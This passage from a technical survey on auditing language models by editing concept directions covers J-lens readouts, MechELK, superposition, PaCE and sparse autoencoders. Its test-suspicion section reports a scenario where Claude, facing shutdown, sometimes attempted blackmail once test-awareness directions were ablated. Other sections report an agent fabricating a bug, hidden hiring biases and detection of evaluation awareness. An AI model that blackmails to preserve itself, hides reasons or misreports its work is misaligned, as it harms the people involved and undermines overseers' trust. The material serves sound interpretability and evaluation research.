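Its definition of a reported concept, however, is broad enough to include one that the response dismisses as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast's responses often mentioned an applicant's likely ethnicity and, for loans, added that it had no bearing on the decision. The procedure therefore filtered out many concepts for Grok, although Arcuschin and colleagues write that the underlying biases still exist. For an auditor, a model that uses race while its responses call race irrelevant is at least as worrying as one that uses race without mentioning it.

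Changing the inputs shows that a cue matters, and it works on commercial models whose activations aren't available. Editing the activations can also test whether different cues act through the same concept, as names and colleges seem to in the hiring study. This method doesn't require a clean rewrite of every résumé, but the direction may be wrong and the edit may damage the model.

Arcuschin and colleagues used the same source of résumés as Karvonen and Marks and tested two of the models that Karvonen and Marks edited. They found an unreported preference of 3.3 points for Black applicants in Gemma-3 12B and one of 5.0 points for women in Gemma-3 27B. Together, the two studies provide evidence that a demographic concept affects these models' hiring decisions without appearing in their reasoning, and that an edit along demographic directions reduces such effects. Because the studies used different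 prompts, a direct test would still need to apply the edit while the model writes its reasoning and count how many of the unreported preferences disappear.

Karvonen and Marks made a first attempt to find demographic concepts inside models that write out their reasoning. They estimated how much each component of a sparse autoencoder contributed to the choice between yes and no, both in the final output and in the words that an activation about 70% of the way through the network already made likely. Demographic components stood out more at the earlier point. This suggests that the model may represent the applicant's demographics in its later layers and then suppress them in the text. Karvonen and Marks treat the result as exploratory because they examined few models and had many choices in how to run the analysis.

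## Editing the concepts a language model is ready to put into words

A race direction computed from names can show that a model uses race, but not whether the model could have named race if asked in the right way. An auditor needs to know this because leaving out a reason the model could state is a different problem from having no way to state it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) studied this difference in the Claude models made by their employer, Anthropic. They start from a word and compute which change in the activation would make the model more likely to say it, rather than comparing inputs that differ in a concept.

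### A direction for every token

A small change to an activation h at one layer and position changes the final layer's activation at that position and at later ones. The *Jacobian* is the matrix of slopes that describes this effect. It gives the change in each number of the final activation per unit of change in each number of h. Gurnee and colleagues compute one averaged Jacobian for each layer:

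J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, every starting position, and every final-layer position from the starting position onwards. They then multiply J by the unembedding matrix W, which the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token. The product WJ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. That row is the token's *J-lens (Jacobian lens) vector*, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to say the token now or later.

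Averaging the slopes across prompts separates a model's general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one prompt. Suppose the activation has two entries, and the score for "rugby" has slopes (2, 3) in one prompt and (2, −3) in another. The average is (2, 0). The second entry affects the score in both prompts but in opposite directions, so it isn't part of the general tendency to say "rugby".

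The same matrix can read an activation. Multiplying h by J, normalising the result and applying W gives a ranked list of tokens. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in most of the experiments, the lists make little sense in the first third of the layers. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, they often contain words that are neither in the prompt nor about to appear in the output. When the model read code with a bug, for instance, the list included "ERROR". In the last few layers, the list mostly predicts the next token. (An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to h without J. It works well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones.)

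There are more tokens than dimensions, so any activation can be written as a sum of J-lens vectors in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sums of a few vectors, usually at most 25, with non-negative coefficients. They call the set of all such sums the *J-space*. The part of an activation inside the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance, so most of what a model represents is outside it.

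### Steering, ablating and swapping

A J-lens vector can be used in the same edits as any other concept direction, including steering and ablation (the projection edit with zero as the target).

The third intervention, a *swap*, replaces one concept with another. Let v₁ be the vector of the concept to remove and v₂ the vector of the concept to insert. The method first finds the amounts c₁ and c₂ for which c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ comes closest to h. It then exchanges the two amounts:

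h′ = h + (c₁ − c₂)(v₂ − v₁)

Gurnee and colleagues write this as h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c). The columns of V are v₁ and v₂, c = V⁺h contains the two amounts, V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, and σ swaps the two entries of c.

For example, let "Soccer" have the vector (1, 0, 0) and "Rugby" the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), which overlap because both are sports. If the activation is h = (5, 0, 7), it contains 5 units of "Soccer" and none of "Rugby". The swap replaces the 5 units of "Soccer" with 5 units of "Rugby" and leaves the unrelated third coordinate at 7, so h′ = (3, 4, 7).

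Exchanging the dot products would not work as well. The dot product of h with "Soccer" is 5. Its dot product with "Rugby" is 3, even though h contains no "Rugby", because the two concept vectors overlap. Using 5 and 3 as the amounts to exchange would give (4.2, 1.6, 7), which still has a larger component along "Soccer" (4.2) than along "Rugby" (3.8).

A swap needs no outside reference value, but it does almost nothing when the amounts of both concepts are close to zero. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts in prompts that asked for different facts about them. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Swaps between countries gave the right new answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words never did at normal strength. The number words were only weakly present along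 their J-lens vectors before the swap. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the lens doesn't find, so a failed swap is poor evidence that a model doesn't use a concept.

Ablation has a different weakness. Projecting out a J-lens vector may leave part of the concept in the activation, because the vector is closer to a filter than to a pattern. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if activations follow a normal distribution, the average slope of a word's probability equals the inverse covariance of the activations times their covariance with that probability. This is also the formula for a least-squares filter.

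### Changing what the model reports

In the simplest test, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens readout just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every token position, it answered "Rugby". They repeated the test across 14 categories, such as countries and animals, choosing only new items outside the original top ten. The swaps moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

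This result is less surprising because the method selects J-lens vectors for their effect on what the model says. A more informative test is whether other representations of the same concept can also change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues computed ordinary concept directions by recording the activation after the request "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They split each direction into a J-space part, which is the best-fitting sum of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part contained only 6% to 7% of the direction's variance, but swaps along it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

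The comparison scaled both parts to the same size. The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance and so about a quarter of the direction's length, which means the scaling enlarged it almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The result shows that the J-space part affects the report far more per unit of change, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

A second test used concepts that the model had not chosen. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and began its reply for it with a claim to have detected one. They added a single J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", while the model was reading the user's message. In most trials, the model named the planted concept only when its reply reached the point of identifying the thought. The J-space parts of ordinary concept directions worked nearly as well, but the remainders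 rarely worked, even at several times the strength.

Injection shows where the content of a model's report comes from. An auditor can't use it alone to find out what the model was already considering, because the model might not have had the thought without the edit.

### The clamping test

The remainder still had a small effect on the report. It might have influenced the answer directly, or later layers might have used it to reconstruct the concept inside the J-space. To test which, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the edit while *clamping* the concept's J-lens coordinates, which means holding them at their values from the unedited run at every position and layer. This kept the change from entering the J-space. The effect of the remainder then disappeared in the swap experiment and nearly disappeared in the injection experiment.

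For verbal reports, however, the clamp makes that outcome almost unavoidable, because the clamped concept and the measured answer are both "Rugby". In the last layers, the J-lens vector for "Rugby" largely determines the probability of saying "Rugby", so holding its coordinate fixed there would block the answer no matter how the model arrived at it.

A test with two-step questions avoids this problem because the concept and the answer are different words. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider, but neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swaps of the answers, which suggests that the "spider" swap did not work just because the "spider"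 vector already contained some of "8".

The table compares the two kinds of test. For two-step questions, the researchers computed the concept direction from other prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, then split it using 25 J-lens vectors.

| | Naming a chosen item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in the J-space | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Success with J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
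| Success with the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success with the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Success with the remainder, clamped | 0% | 6% |

Success means reaching the top five answers in the first column and the top answer in the second. In the two-step questions, the remainder had a substantial effect, and most of that effect depended on a change in the J-space. These results are better evidence that models reason with the same representations they report from, because the definition of a J-lens vector does not guarantee that changing "spider" will change a number.

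### Using a fact without the reportable form

A model can also use information without relying on its J-space representation. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, without stating the language, and set tasks that all depended on it. They then swapped the language in the J-space at the tokens of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage when the swap replaced "Spanish" with "French":

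| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | yes | yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first three kinds of question changed to match the swap almost every time, while the output on the last two tasks hardly changed. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readout during all five tasks, so the readout, like an ordinary probe, can show that a concept is present without showing that the model is using it.

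The location of the edit may explain part of this result. The swap changed only the question's tokens, and a model continuing a passage can take the language directly from the passage. A stronger test would edit the passage as well.

A second experiment used the length of lines of text. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number words appeared and the model answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65". The same swap had no effect on where the model broke the lines, partly because there was almost nothing in the J-space to swap. That absence is also the main finding, since the model used the length without putting it in the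 form it uses for reports.

A direction fitted on examples of a concept and a direction for the concept's name can measure different things. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. "Python" became much stronger in the J-lens readout, but a separate probe for Python code, which excluded the J-space, barely moved. Real Python code did move the probe. A past-tense sentence strongly activated the probe for past tense, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

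If an auditor finds that a model used a concept but left it out of its stated reasons, there are at least two possible explanations. The concept may have been in a form the model could report but didn't write down, or the model may have used it in a form it can't readily report. In the second case, the model may give a false account of its reasons without trying to conceal anything.

One experiment may be an example of the first case. The researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin an answer by choosing an option that it normally rejected, such as keeping food cheap over improving animal welfare. Right after that, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-lens readout, but the model still argued for the option in 88% of cases. The readout suggests an objection that the model never wrote, but without an edit it doesn't show that the objection affected anything.

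The hiring study by Karvonen and Marks could be extended in the same way. Their race direction is a difference between averages, so most of it may lie outside the J-space. Editing the J-space part and the remainder separately would help show which of them affects decisions. If only the remainder did, it would seem more likely that the models don't mention race because they can't report it than because they choose not to.

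### Removing the suspicion of a test

Gurnee and colleagues ablated a model's suspicion that it is being tested, a concept that worries people who evaluate AI systems. In their scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read the emails, the J-lens readout showed words such as "leverage" and "survival". But the readout also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

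The researchers selected 28 tokens related to tests and artificial situations, including "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing". They removed the corresponding J-lens vectors at all token positions, in the layers from 38% to 92% of the way through the network. They then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation.

| | Without ablation | With ablation |
|---|---|---|
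| Written reasoning calls the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The fall from 71% to 3% is weak evidence that the suspicion disappeared, because ablating the vector for "testing" makes the model less likely to write "testing" whether or not it still suspects a test. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a concept such as France, and asked it either to name that country or to name a different one. Ablating "France" in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. In early workspace layers (38% to 54% of the way through), the ablation hardly affected naming but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. The early representation seems to matter for using the concept, and the late one for saying it. The blackmail experiment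 edited both ranges, so it can't show whether the model stopped suspecting a test or only became less able to write about it.

The blackmail attempts are more informative because they are a change in behaviour, not just in vocabulary. Still, the ablation could have caused them by changing the written reasoning. Without the ablation, the model usually wrote that the situation was a test before it decided what to do. If the ablation kept that sentence out of the text, the model could no longer refer back to it. Written text can substitute for the J-space in other tasks, since removing J-space contents harmed performance on maths problems much less when the model wrote out its steps. Running the scenario without written reasoning would isolate the effect of a suspicion the model does not write down.

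The experiment revealed a conditional disposition. With these 28 directions removed, Sonnet 4.5 sometimes attempts blackmail in a scenario in which it otherwise never did. It didn't reveal a hidden plan to blackmail people, and the 7% rate is not an estimate for ordinary use, where nobody removes directions from the model. In 167 of the 180 runs the model still made no attempt. In most of these it argued from principle, for example that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation. (The rate is also uncertain with only 13 attempts, and the paper gives no comparison in which the researchers ablated unrelated directions in this scenario.)

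It is also only partly a case of an unreported concept, because the model wrote that it was in a test in 71% of the original runs. The early "fake" and "fictional" readouts are most useful for the other 29%, where the model's reasoning does not mention a test.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tried to measure the suspicion across many transcripts. Their score is the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the J-lens readout, minus the average for 100 unrelated words. On audits of Claude Opus 4.6, they compared it with a method that takes more compute and translates activations into sentences. A random position that the other method flagged for unstated suspicion scores higher than a random unflagged one about 85% of the time. Rewriting test prompts to resemble real use lowered the average score on all 11 sets of prompts, but the drop was statistically significant on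 only eight. Six of 16 evaluations scored no higher than internal conversations with Claude, so a low score doesn't show that a model mistakes a test for real use.

### An unwritten concept that training put there

A training experiment gives a cleaner example of a concept that affects behaviour without appearing in the text. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on ethical principles when a user interrupted a task and asked for them. They supervised only these reflections. In the tests, nobody asked for a reflection and the model didn't write one.

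One test gave the model a transcript in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. The model then had to write a progress report. Scores ranged from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting it as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Training also strengthened words such as "ethical" and "honestly" in the J-lens readout before the model began its report. Ablating the vectors of 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22.

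The same ablation left the untrained model at 0.25, so the ablation probably doesn't simply cause dishonesty. The trained model seems to have relied on concepts that it didn't write down, although a list of 176 words is too broad to show which concepts mattered.

A second test, with instructions to deceive a user, gave a less clear result. Training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablating 63 words raised it to 0.23. But the ablation also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the increase may be unrelated to what the training added.

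### Concepts without a single token

The J-lens has one vector per token, but many concepts have no single-token name. "Blackmail" appeared in the readout only as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that a person had to connect. A list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts relate. For instance, "threat" and "executive" could appear together whether the executive is making the threat or receiving it.

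To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a *template lens*. They chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that stop just before each word would naturally appear. For a word w, let μ_w be the average activation at the end of its passages, μ the average over all the passages, and Σ their covariance. The template vector is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. This is the filter that best separates contexts in which the model is about to say w from the others. With template vectors, the researchers could swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names didn't work.

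The template lens sometimes gives the final answer in early layers and skips the intermediate concept, because it is based on correlation and not on the effect of a change. A few words also rank high in many transcripts where they seem irrelevant, and the researchers removed them.

Another method, the *oracle lens*, doesn't need a fixed vocabulary. One trained model generates phrases for an activation, and another turns each phrase into a vector. Training rewards the first model when a sum of these vectors, with non-negative weights, reconstructs the activation well. At the end of one email in the blackmail scenario, the phrases included "personal leverage over him". This is much easier to interpret than "black", but the method requires two extra trained models, and its vectors explain only 31% of the variance on average after whitening. Gurnee and colleagues use it to read activations, not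 to edit them, so the phrases suggest concepts the model may use, which editing could test.

Habitual behaviour remains a problem even with longer names. A model might break lines correctly without a number in its J-space, and it might do something harmful in the same automatic way if training had reinforced that behaviour enough. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space would catch all misaligned reasoning, although the readout did contain suspicious words in models with deliberately planted objectives. They also can't yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

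Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, links to open code and to commentaries that the company invited from experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability. Outside researchers can't repeat the blackmail experiment on Sonnet 4.5 because they can't edit Claude's activations, but they can use the code to test the lens on models with public weights.

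### How attention brings a concept into reportable form

Gurnee and colleagues don't explain how a concept enters the J-space. Their comparison with a workspace might suggest a gate that admits a concept already present at a given position. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, looked for such a gate in open-weight models, mainly Qwen3.6-27B. His prompts contained the same passage but set different tasks. One asked for the passage's language, another required the model to find the language in a table and answer with the matching symbol, and a control task didn't depend on the language.

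The language's name ranked higher in the J-lens readout during the table task than during the control, although the model was 94% accurate on both. A single linear probe could decode the language in every condition, with accuracy ranging from 57.5% in the control to 80.8% when the task asked for the language. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached about 9%. The tasks therefore differed more in how readily the model could name the language than in whether the information was present.

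Mazaheri then took activations from a prompt about another language and substituted them at the position where the model processes what the question requires. He checked how strongly the new language appeared in the readout a few layers later. At layer 39 of 64, the effect was at least 17 times as large as at any layer below a window in the middle of the network. Most of it came from attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other positions. The effect was far less concentrated in the control task, so attention seems to bring the language into that position when the task requires it. Mazaheri couldn't trace the route back to the passage. The factor of 17 also depends on the measure, and the window doesn't show up with a percentile rank, which hardly distinguishes between words near the top of the list.

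These results make the choice of layer important when editing a concept. A concept inserted below the window is lost before it can affect the later readout, and replacing the activation above the window starts to destroy the computation. An edit at one layer can therefore fail even if the model uses the concept, so researchers should try a range of layers before concluding anything from a null result.

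Mazaheri also shows why the readout can't replace an edit. Three components of the model changed the J-lens readout by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. A word's rank in the readout is also a poor guide to whether it belongs to the sparse sum that defines the J-space, with a correlation of only 0.24.

### MechELK: steering a model towards what it knows

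The blackmail experiment removes a concept and watches the behaviour. Another approach strengthens a representation until the model states what it supposedly knows. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, propose a method of this kind for questions that a model answers wrongly or evasively. It has three stages:

1. **Locate.** Add each possible answer to the question, and use a sparse autoencoder to find directions that are more active with the correct answer than with the wrong ones. Choose the layer where copying in the activation from the correct-answer prompt most increases the probability of that answer.
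2. **Verify.** Move the activation a small distance ε each way along every candidate direction v, and compute [P(correct | h + εv) − P(correct | h − εv)] / 2ε. Keep the directions for which this slope exceeds a threshold.
3. **Elicit.** Add a multiple of the weighted sum of these directions to the activation, and take the model's most likely answer.

Park and colleagues tested the method on questions that invite common misconceptions, on models trained to answer incorrectly, and on 400 scenarios about deception. They report accuracies between 79.6% and 87.4%. They mainly compared it with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which scored between 65.9% and 81.2%. CCS looks for a direction that separates true from false statements by their consistency, without using the correct answers.

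All three stages use the correct answer to the question being tested, so these accuracies don't show that the models knew the answers. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options and gives each a probability of 25%. If the researcher marks B as correct, the method looks for directions that make B more likely and then pushes the model along them. It would do the same for C if the researcher marked C. The model may therefore give the marked answer because the researcher supplied it. The comparison with CCS is unfair for the same reason.

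Park and colleagues prove that a small step along a direction that passes the second stage makes the correct answer more likely. They present this as proof of latent knowledge, but it doesn't follow that a larger step would make that answer the most likely one. Even if it did, this would show only that someone can steer the model to that answer.

The reported averages are also inconsistent. The abstract gives an accuracy of 84.7% and an advantage of 6.2% over CCS, but the six results in the main table average 83.4%, with an advantage of 9.4 percentage points.

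A simple control would be to run the procedure with a wrong answer marked as correct. If the models then gave the wrong answer nearly as often as they had given the right one, the method would be measuring how easy they are to steer. A better design would learn one direction from questions with known answers and apply it unchanged to new questions. Because the researcher could not pass the answer to the model this way, a rise in accuracy would be much stronger evidence that the model already knew it.

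## When one direction carries several meanings

An edit along a concept direction is evidence about that concept only if the direction represents the concept and little else. For example, the race direction in the hiring study may also have represented prestige or disadvantage. Such mixtures can come from the model, the examples used to find the direction, or the word that names the concept.

### Superposition and polysemantic features

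Under superposition, a model represents more concepts than an activation has dimensions, so some concept directions have to overlap. Let the activation be h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction of concept i and fᵢ is its amount. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and the evidence, describe what happens when something reads the activation along a direction vᵢ. Leaving noise aside, the result is

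vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ

The first term is the signal. The sum is *interference* from every other concept in the input whose direction overlaps with vᵢ.

A network can tolerate interference because most concepts are absent from most inputs. In the smallest example in the survey, two concepts share a single dimension, h = f₁ − f₂. Here h is positive when the first concept is present and negative when the second is, so a simple non-linear step can read both. This step fails only when both are present, because they cancel and h = 0. The best linear readout recovers only half of each concept's variance, no matter how rarely the two occur together, so a linear probe can do badly on a concept that the network represents well.

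Having more directions than dimensions forces some directions to overlap, but only slightly. For d unit directions in m dimensions, with d > m, the largest absolute cosine between any two must be at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). With 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, that is about 0.02. These small overlaps can add up. If 100 other concepts are each present in an amount of 1, and each overlaps with the direction being measured by 0.02 with a random sign, the total interference is typically around 0.2. But a cosine of 0.6 between two concept directions needs another explanation, such as a relation between the concepts or an error in estimating the directions.

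A *polysemantic feature* responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers often use the term for neurons, meaning single entries of the activation, and superposition is only one possible cause. Suppose an activation has two neurons, and two concepts have directions at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, yet an edit along one concept's direction doesn't change the activation along the other. Polysemantic neurons are therefore no obstacle to editing along directions, but a polysemantic direction is, because an edit along it affects several concepts at once.

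### Four ways to credit the wrong concept

| Situation | Example | What an edit does | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction serves unrelated concepts | Legal terms and French text raise the same component | Removes both | Separating the concepts by the component's strength, or trying another layer |
| Distinct directions overlap | "Over sixty" and "long credit history" have a cosine of 0.6 | Removes one and part of the other | Oblique projection, if both directions are known |
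| Concepts co-occur in the examples | Most of the older applicants also have long credit histories | Removes a mixture, even if the model keeps the concepts apart | Examples in which the concepts vary separately |
| One word has several senses | "Black" can be a colour or a race | May find nothing to remove | Checking which sense the model represents in the prompt under test |

Overlap between two directions in the model is easy to confuse with co-occurrence of the two concepts in the data. Suppose the model represents age and credit history at right angles, but applicants over sixty average 4 units more than other applicants along the age direction and 3 units more along the credit direction. The difference between the group averages is (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length one, so it has a cosine of 0.6 with the credit direction. If the researcher matches the groups on credit history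 and recomputes the direction, it becomes (1, 0) and the overlap disappears. Matching wouldn't remove an overlap between the model's own directions for age and credit history.

### The overlap calculation

Now suppose the overlap is in the model. Let u be the unit direction for "over sixty" and v the unit direction for "long credit history", with u·v = 0.6. A forty-year-old applicant with a long credit history has the activation h = 5v, to which age contributes nothing. A later layer computes v·h and approves the loan if the result is above 4. Here v·h = 5, so the model approves the loan.

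An auditor who suspects age bias projects out u. The component along u is u·h = 5 × 0.6 = 3, so the edit subtracts 3u:

h′ = 5v − 3u

v·h′ = 5 − 3 × 0.6 = 3.2

The model now rejects the applicant. The auditor sees that removing "over sixty" changed the decision, finds no mention of age in the model's reasoning, and wrongly records age as an unreported concept. The model used credit history, and may well have reported it.

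Changing the edit's target value doesn't solve this. If an applicant's activation is a·v and the edit sets the component along u to b, the readout becomes 0.64a + 0.6b. Differences in credit history shrink by 36%, the square of the cosine between u and v, whatever b is.

Adding noise has the same problem, because adding εu changes the readout to 5 + 0.6ε. If ε has a standard deviation of 2, the readout has a standard deviation of 1.2 and falls below 4 in about a fifth of runs, so the decision looks sensitive to age. This error is related to SITAR's failure in an entangled latent space. Comparing the result with noise along random directions wouldn't reveal the error, since a random direction hardly overlaps with v.

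The auditor is partly right, because the readout overlaps with u and would give a small boost to an applicant who really was over sixty. But the auditor is wrong to conclude that age affected the decision about this applicant.

The amount of leakage also depends on how later layers read the activation. With u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the applicant's activation is (3, 4). A layer could read credit history along r = (0, 1.25), which gives r·v = 1 and r·u = 0. Like the filters used on the image classifiers, r is chosen to cancel the distractor. The readout is 5 before and after the edit, and noise along u doesn't change it. So you can't tell from the cosine between two concept directions alone whether an edit will give a false result.

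### Oblique projection

If both directions are known, the researcher can estimate both amounts together and then subtract only one. *PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the activation for "red apple". When the two directions overlap, ordinary projection along "red" also removes part of "apple". *Oblique projection* first writes the activation as an amount of "red" plus an amount of "apple" and then deletes the "red" term. The swap of J-lens vectors begins with the same decomposition.

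For the applicant above, the decomposition is 0u + 5v, so there is nothing to delete and the activation stays as it was. An applicant over sixty with the same credit history might have

h = 2u + 5v = (5, 4)

with a readout along v of 6.2. Ordinary projection gives (0, 4) and a readout of 3.2. Oblique projection gives (3, 4) and a readout of 5, which is what credit history contributes without any age. A probe along u still gives 3 after the oblique edit, so someone who checked the result that way would wrongly think that some age was left.

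The difficulty is that v has to be known, and a real activation contains many concepts besides these two. Luo and colleagues therefore built a dictionary of 40,000 directions, one for each of the most frequent words in a collection of English texts. They computed each direction from about 30 short passages that GPT-4 wrote to illustrate the word. But a dictionary with more directions than dimensions allows more than one decomposition. Add a third direction, w = (0, 1), for "owns a home". Then

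(3, 4) = 5v = 3u + 4w

The first applicant might have a long credit history or be a homeowner over sixty. Any blend of the two sums also fits, such as 2.5v + 1.5u + 2w, so the amount of "over sixty" could be anything from 0 to 3. The activation alone doesn't determine which is right.

Sparse coding settles it with a preference for few concepts. PaCE looks for amounts c that make

½‖h − Dc‖² + penalty(c)

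as small as possible, where the columns of D are the directions in the dictionary. One part of the penalty is the sum of the absolute amounts, which is 5 for 5v and 7 for 3u + 4w, so it favours credit history. If the applicant really is a homeowner over sixty, this is the wrong answer, and an edit that removes age will do nothing. The other part of the penalty adds up the squares of the amounts. It is 25 for each of the two pure answers and only 12.5 for the blend, so it pulls the solution towards crediting age with something. Whether the audit finds age in this activation can therefore depend on a setting of the algorithm.

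Luo and colleagues designed PaCE to make models safer and tested it on two Llama 2 chat models. PaCE lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, less than ordinary projection did, even though it removed many concepts and projection removed only "harmful". The 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 54.9% to 54.1% with PaCE and to 52.9% with projection. The smaller model's score fell from 43.4% to 37.1% with PaCE and to 34.1% with projection.

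The safety scores provide less evidence about the geometry. In the smaller model, decomposing activations over 10,000 concepts instead of a small dictionary of emotions raised the score from 50.2% to 57.6%. The largest single gain, from 65.1% to 76.5%, came from removing the top 50 undesirable concepts. None of these tests measures whether PaCE assigned the right amount to a particular concept, which an auditor needs to know.

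### Sparse autoencoders

PaCE's dictionary contains only concepts that somebody named. A *sparse autoencoder* learns its dictionary from the activations, without labels. In the basic version, an encoder turns h into a long list of amounts z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

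‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the amounts to zero. Each entry of z is a *latent*, and the matching column dⱼ of W_dec is its direction. One typical autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 73,728 latents, of which perhaps 80 to 320 are active on a token. To remove a latent, a researcher subtracts zⱼdⱼ from the activation. This is an oblique projection with a learned dictionary. It works as intended only if the latent corresponds to one concept and is active whenever that concept is present.

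*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared latents with ordinary neurons by listing the 80 most active units in Gemma-2-2B for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of the neurons on these lists were common to all four. With an autoencoder of about 16,000 latents, the figure was 18%, and with a larger autoencoder it was lower still. By this measure, latents are less polysemantic than neurons, but many of the most active ones still respond to all four parts of speech.

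They then tried to suppress one class at a time, such as sports among news topics, while leaving the others intact. *Full masking* sets the chosen units to zero. Their own method, called Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), uses the fact that a unit may respond to two concepts at different strengths. It replaces a unit's value x with

x′ = x × (1 − P(concept | x))

where P(concept | x) comes from how often the unit takes values near x for each class. If the value is nine times as likely for sports as for business, and these are the only classes, P is 0.9 and the method keeps a tenth of the value. An older method, AURA, weakens each unit by a fixed factor that depends on how well the unit separates the target class from the rest.

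The table gives the fall in accuracy on the target class minus the average fall on the other classes, in percentage points. Higher values mean greater selectivity. The latents come from an autoencoder that has about 65,000 in total.

| Method | Parts of speech: neurons | Parts of speech: latents | News topics: neurons | News topics: latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APP | 22.4 | 30.2 | 34.7 | 60.1 |
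| AURA | 6.3 | 40.6 | 11.2 | 57.7 |
| Full masking | 11.5 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 60.2 |

Across five datasets, four autoencoders and two measures, APP was more selective on latents than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, and AURA was in all 40. Full masking was more selective on latents in only 19 of the 40. Its good result on news topics is misleading, because the model's confidence fell almost as much on the other topics as on the target.

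Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that partial suppression makes better use of the latents, but the choice of units may matter as much. Full masking picks units with high average activation, including those that respond to every class. Two other partial methods that picked units the same way scored only 5.2 and 9.5 points on parts of speech with these latents. APP and AURA both take the other classes into account, which requires labelled examples of every class the researcher wants to protect. An auditor rarely has a complete list of what else a direction might contain.

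Autoencoders can also help to clean up a direction that someone has found in the usual way. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, start with examples that do and don't show a concept, and score each latent by

s = |difference between the two averages| / (sum of the two variances)

Zhao and colleagues multiply the highest-scoring latents by a factor between 10 and 100, rebuild the activations, and compute the concept direction from the result. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the new directions succeeded more often for all six concepts, which included sycophancy and political speech. They report improvements of 4 to 16 percentage points, but their results include one of only 2 points, for corrigibility, which is a single prompt out of the 50 tested per concept. The method also has dozens of combinations of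 settings, and picking the best one on the same prompts would inflate the gains.

A better steering vector may still mix several concepts. If the older applicants in the examples also have longer credit histories, the latents for both age and credit history will separate the groups and get high scores, and the procedure would amplify both.

### Latents that split or fail to activate

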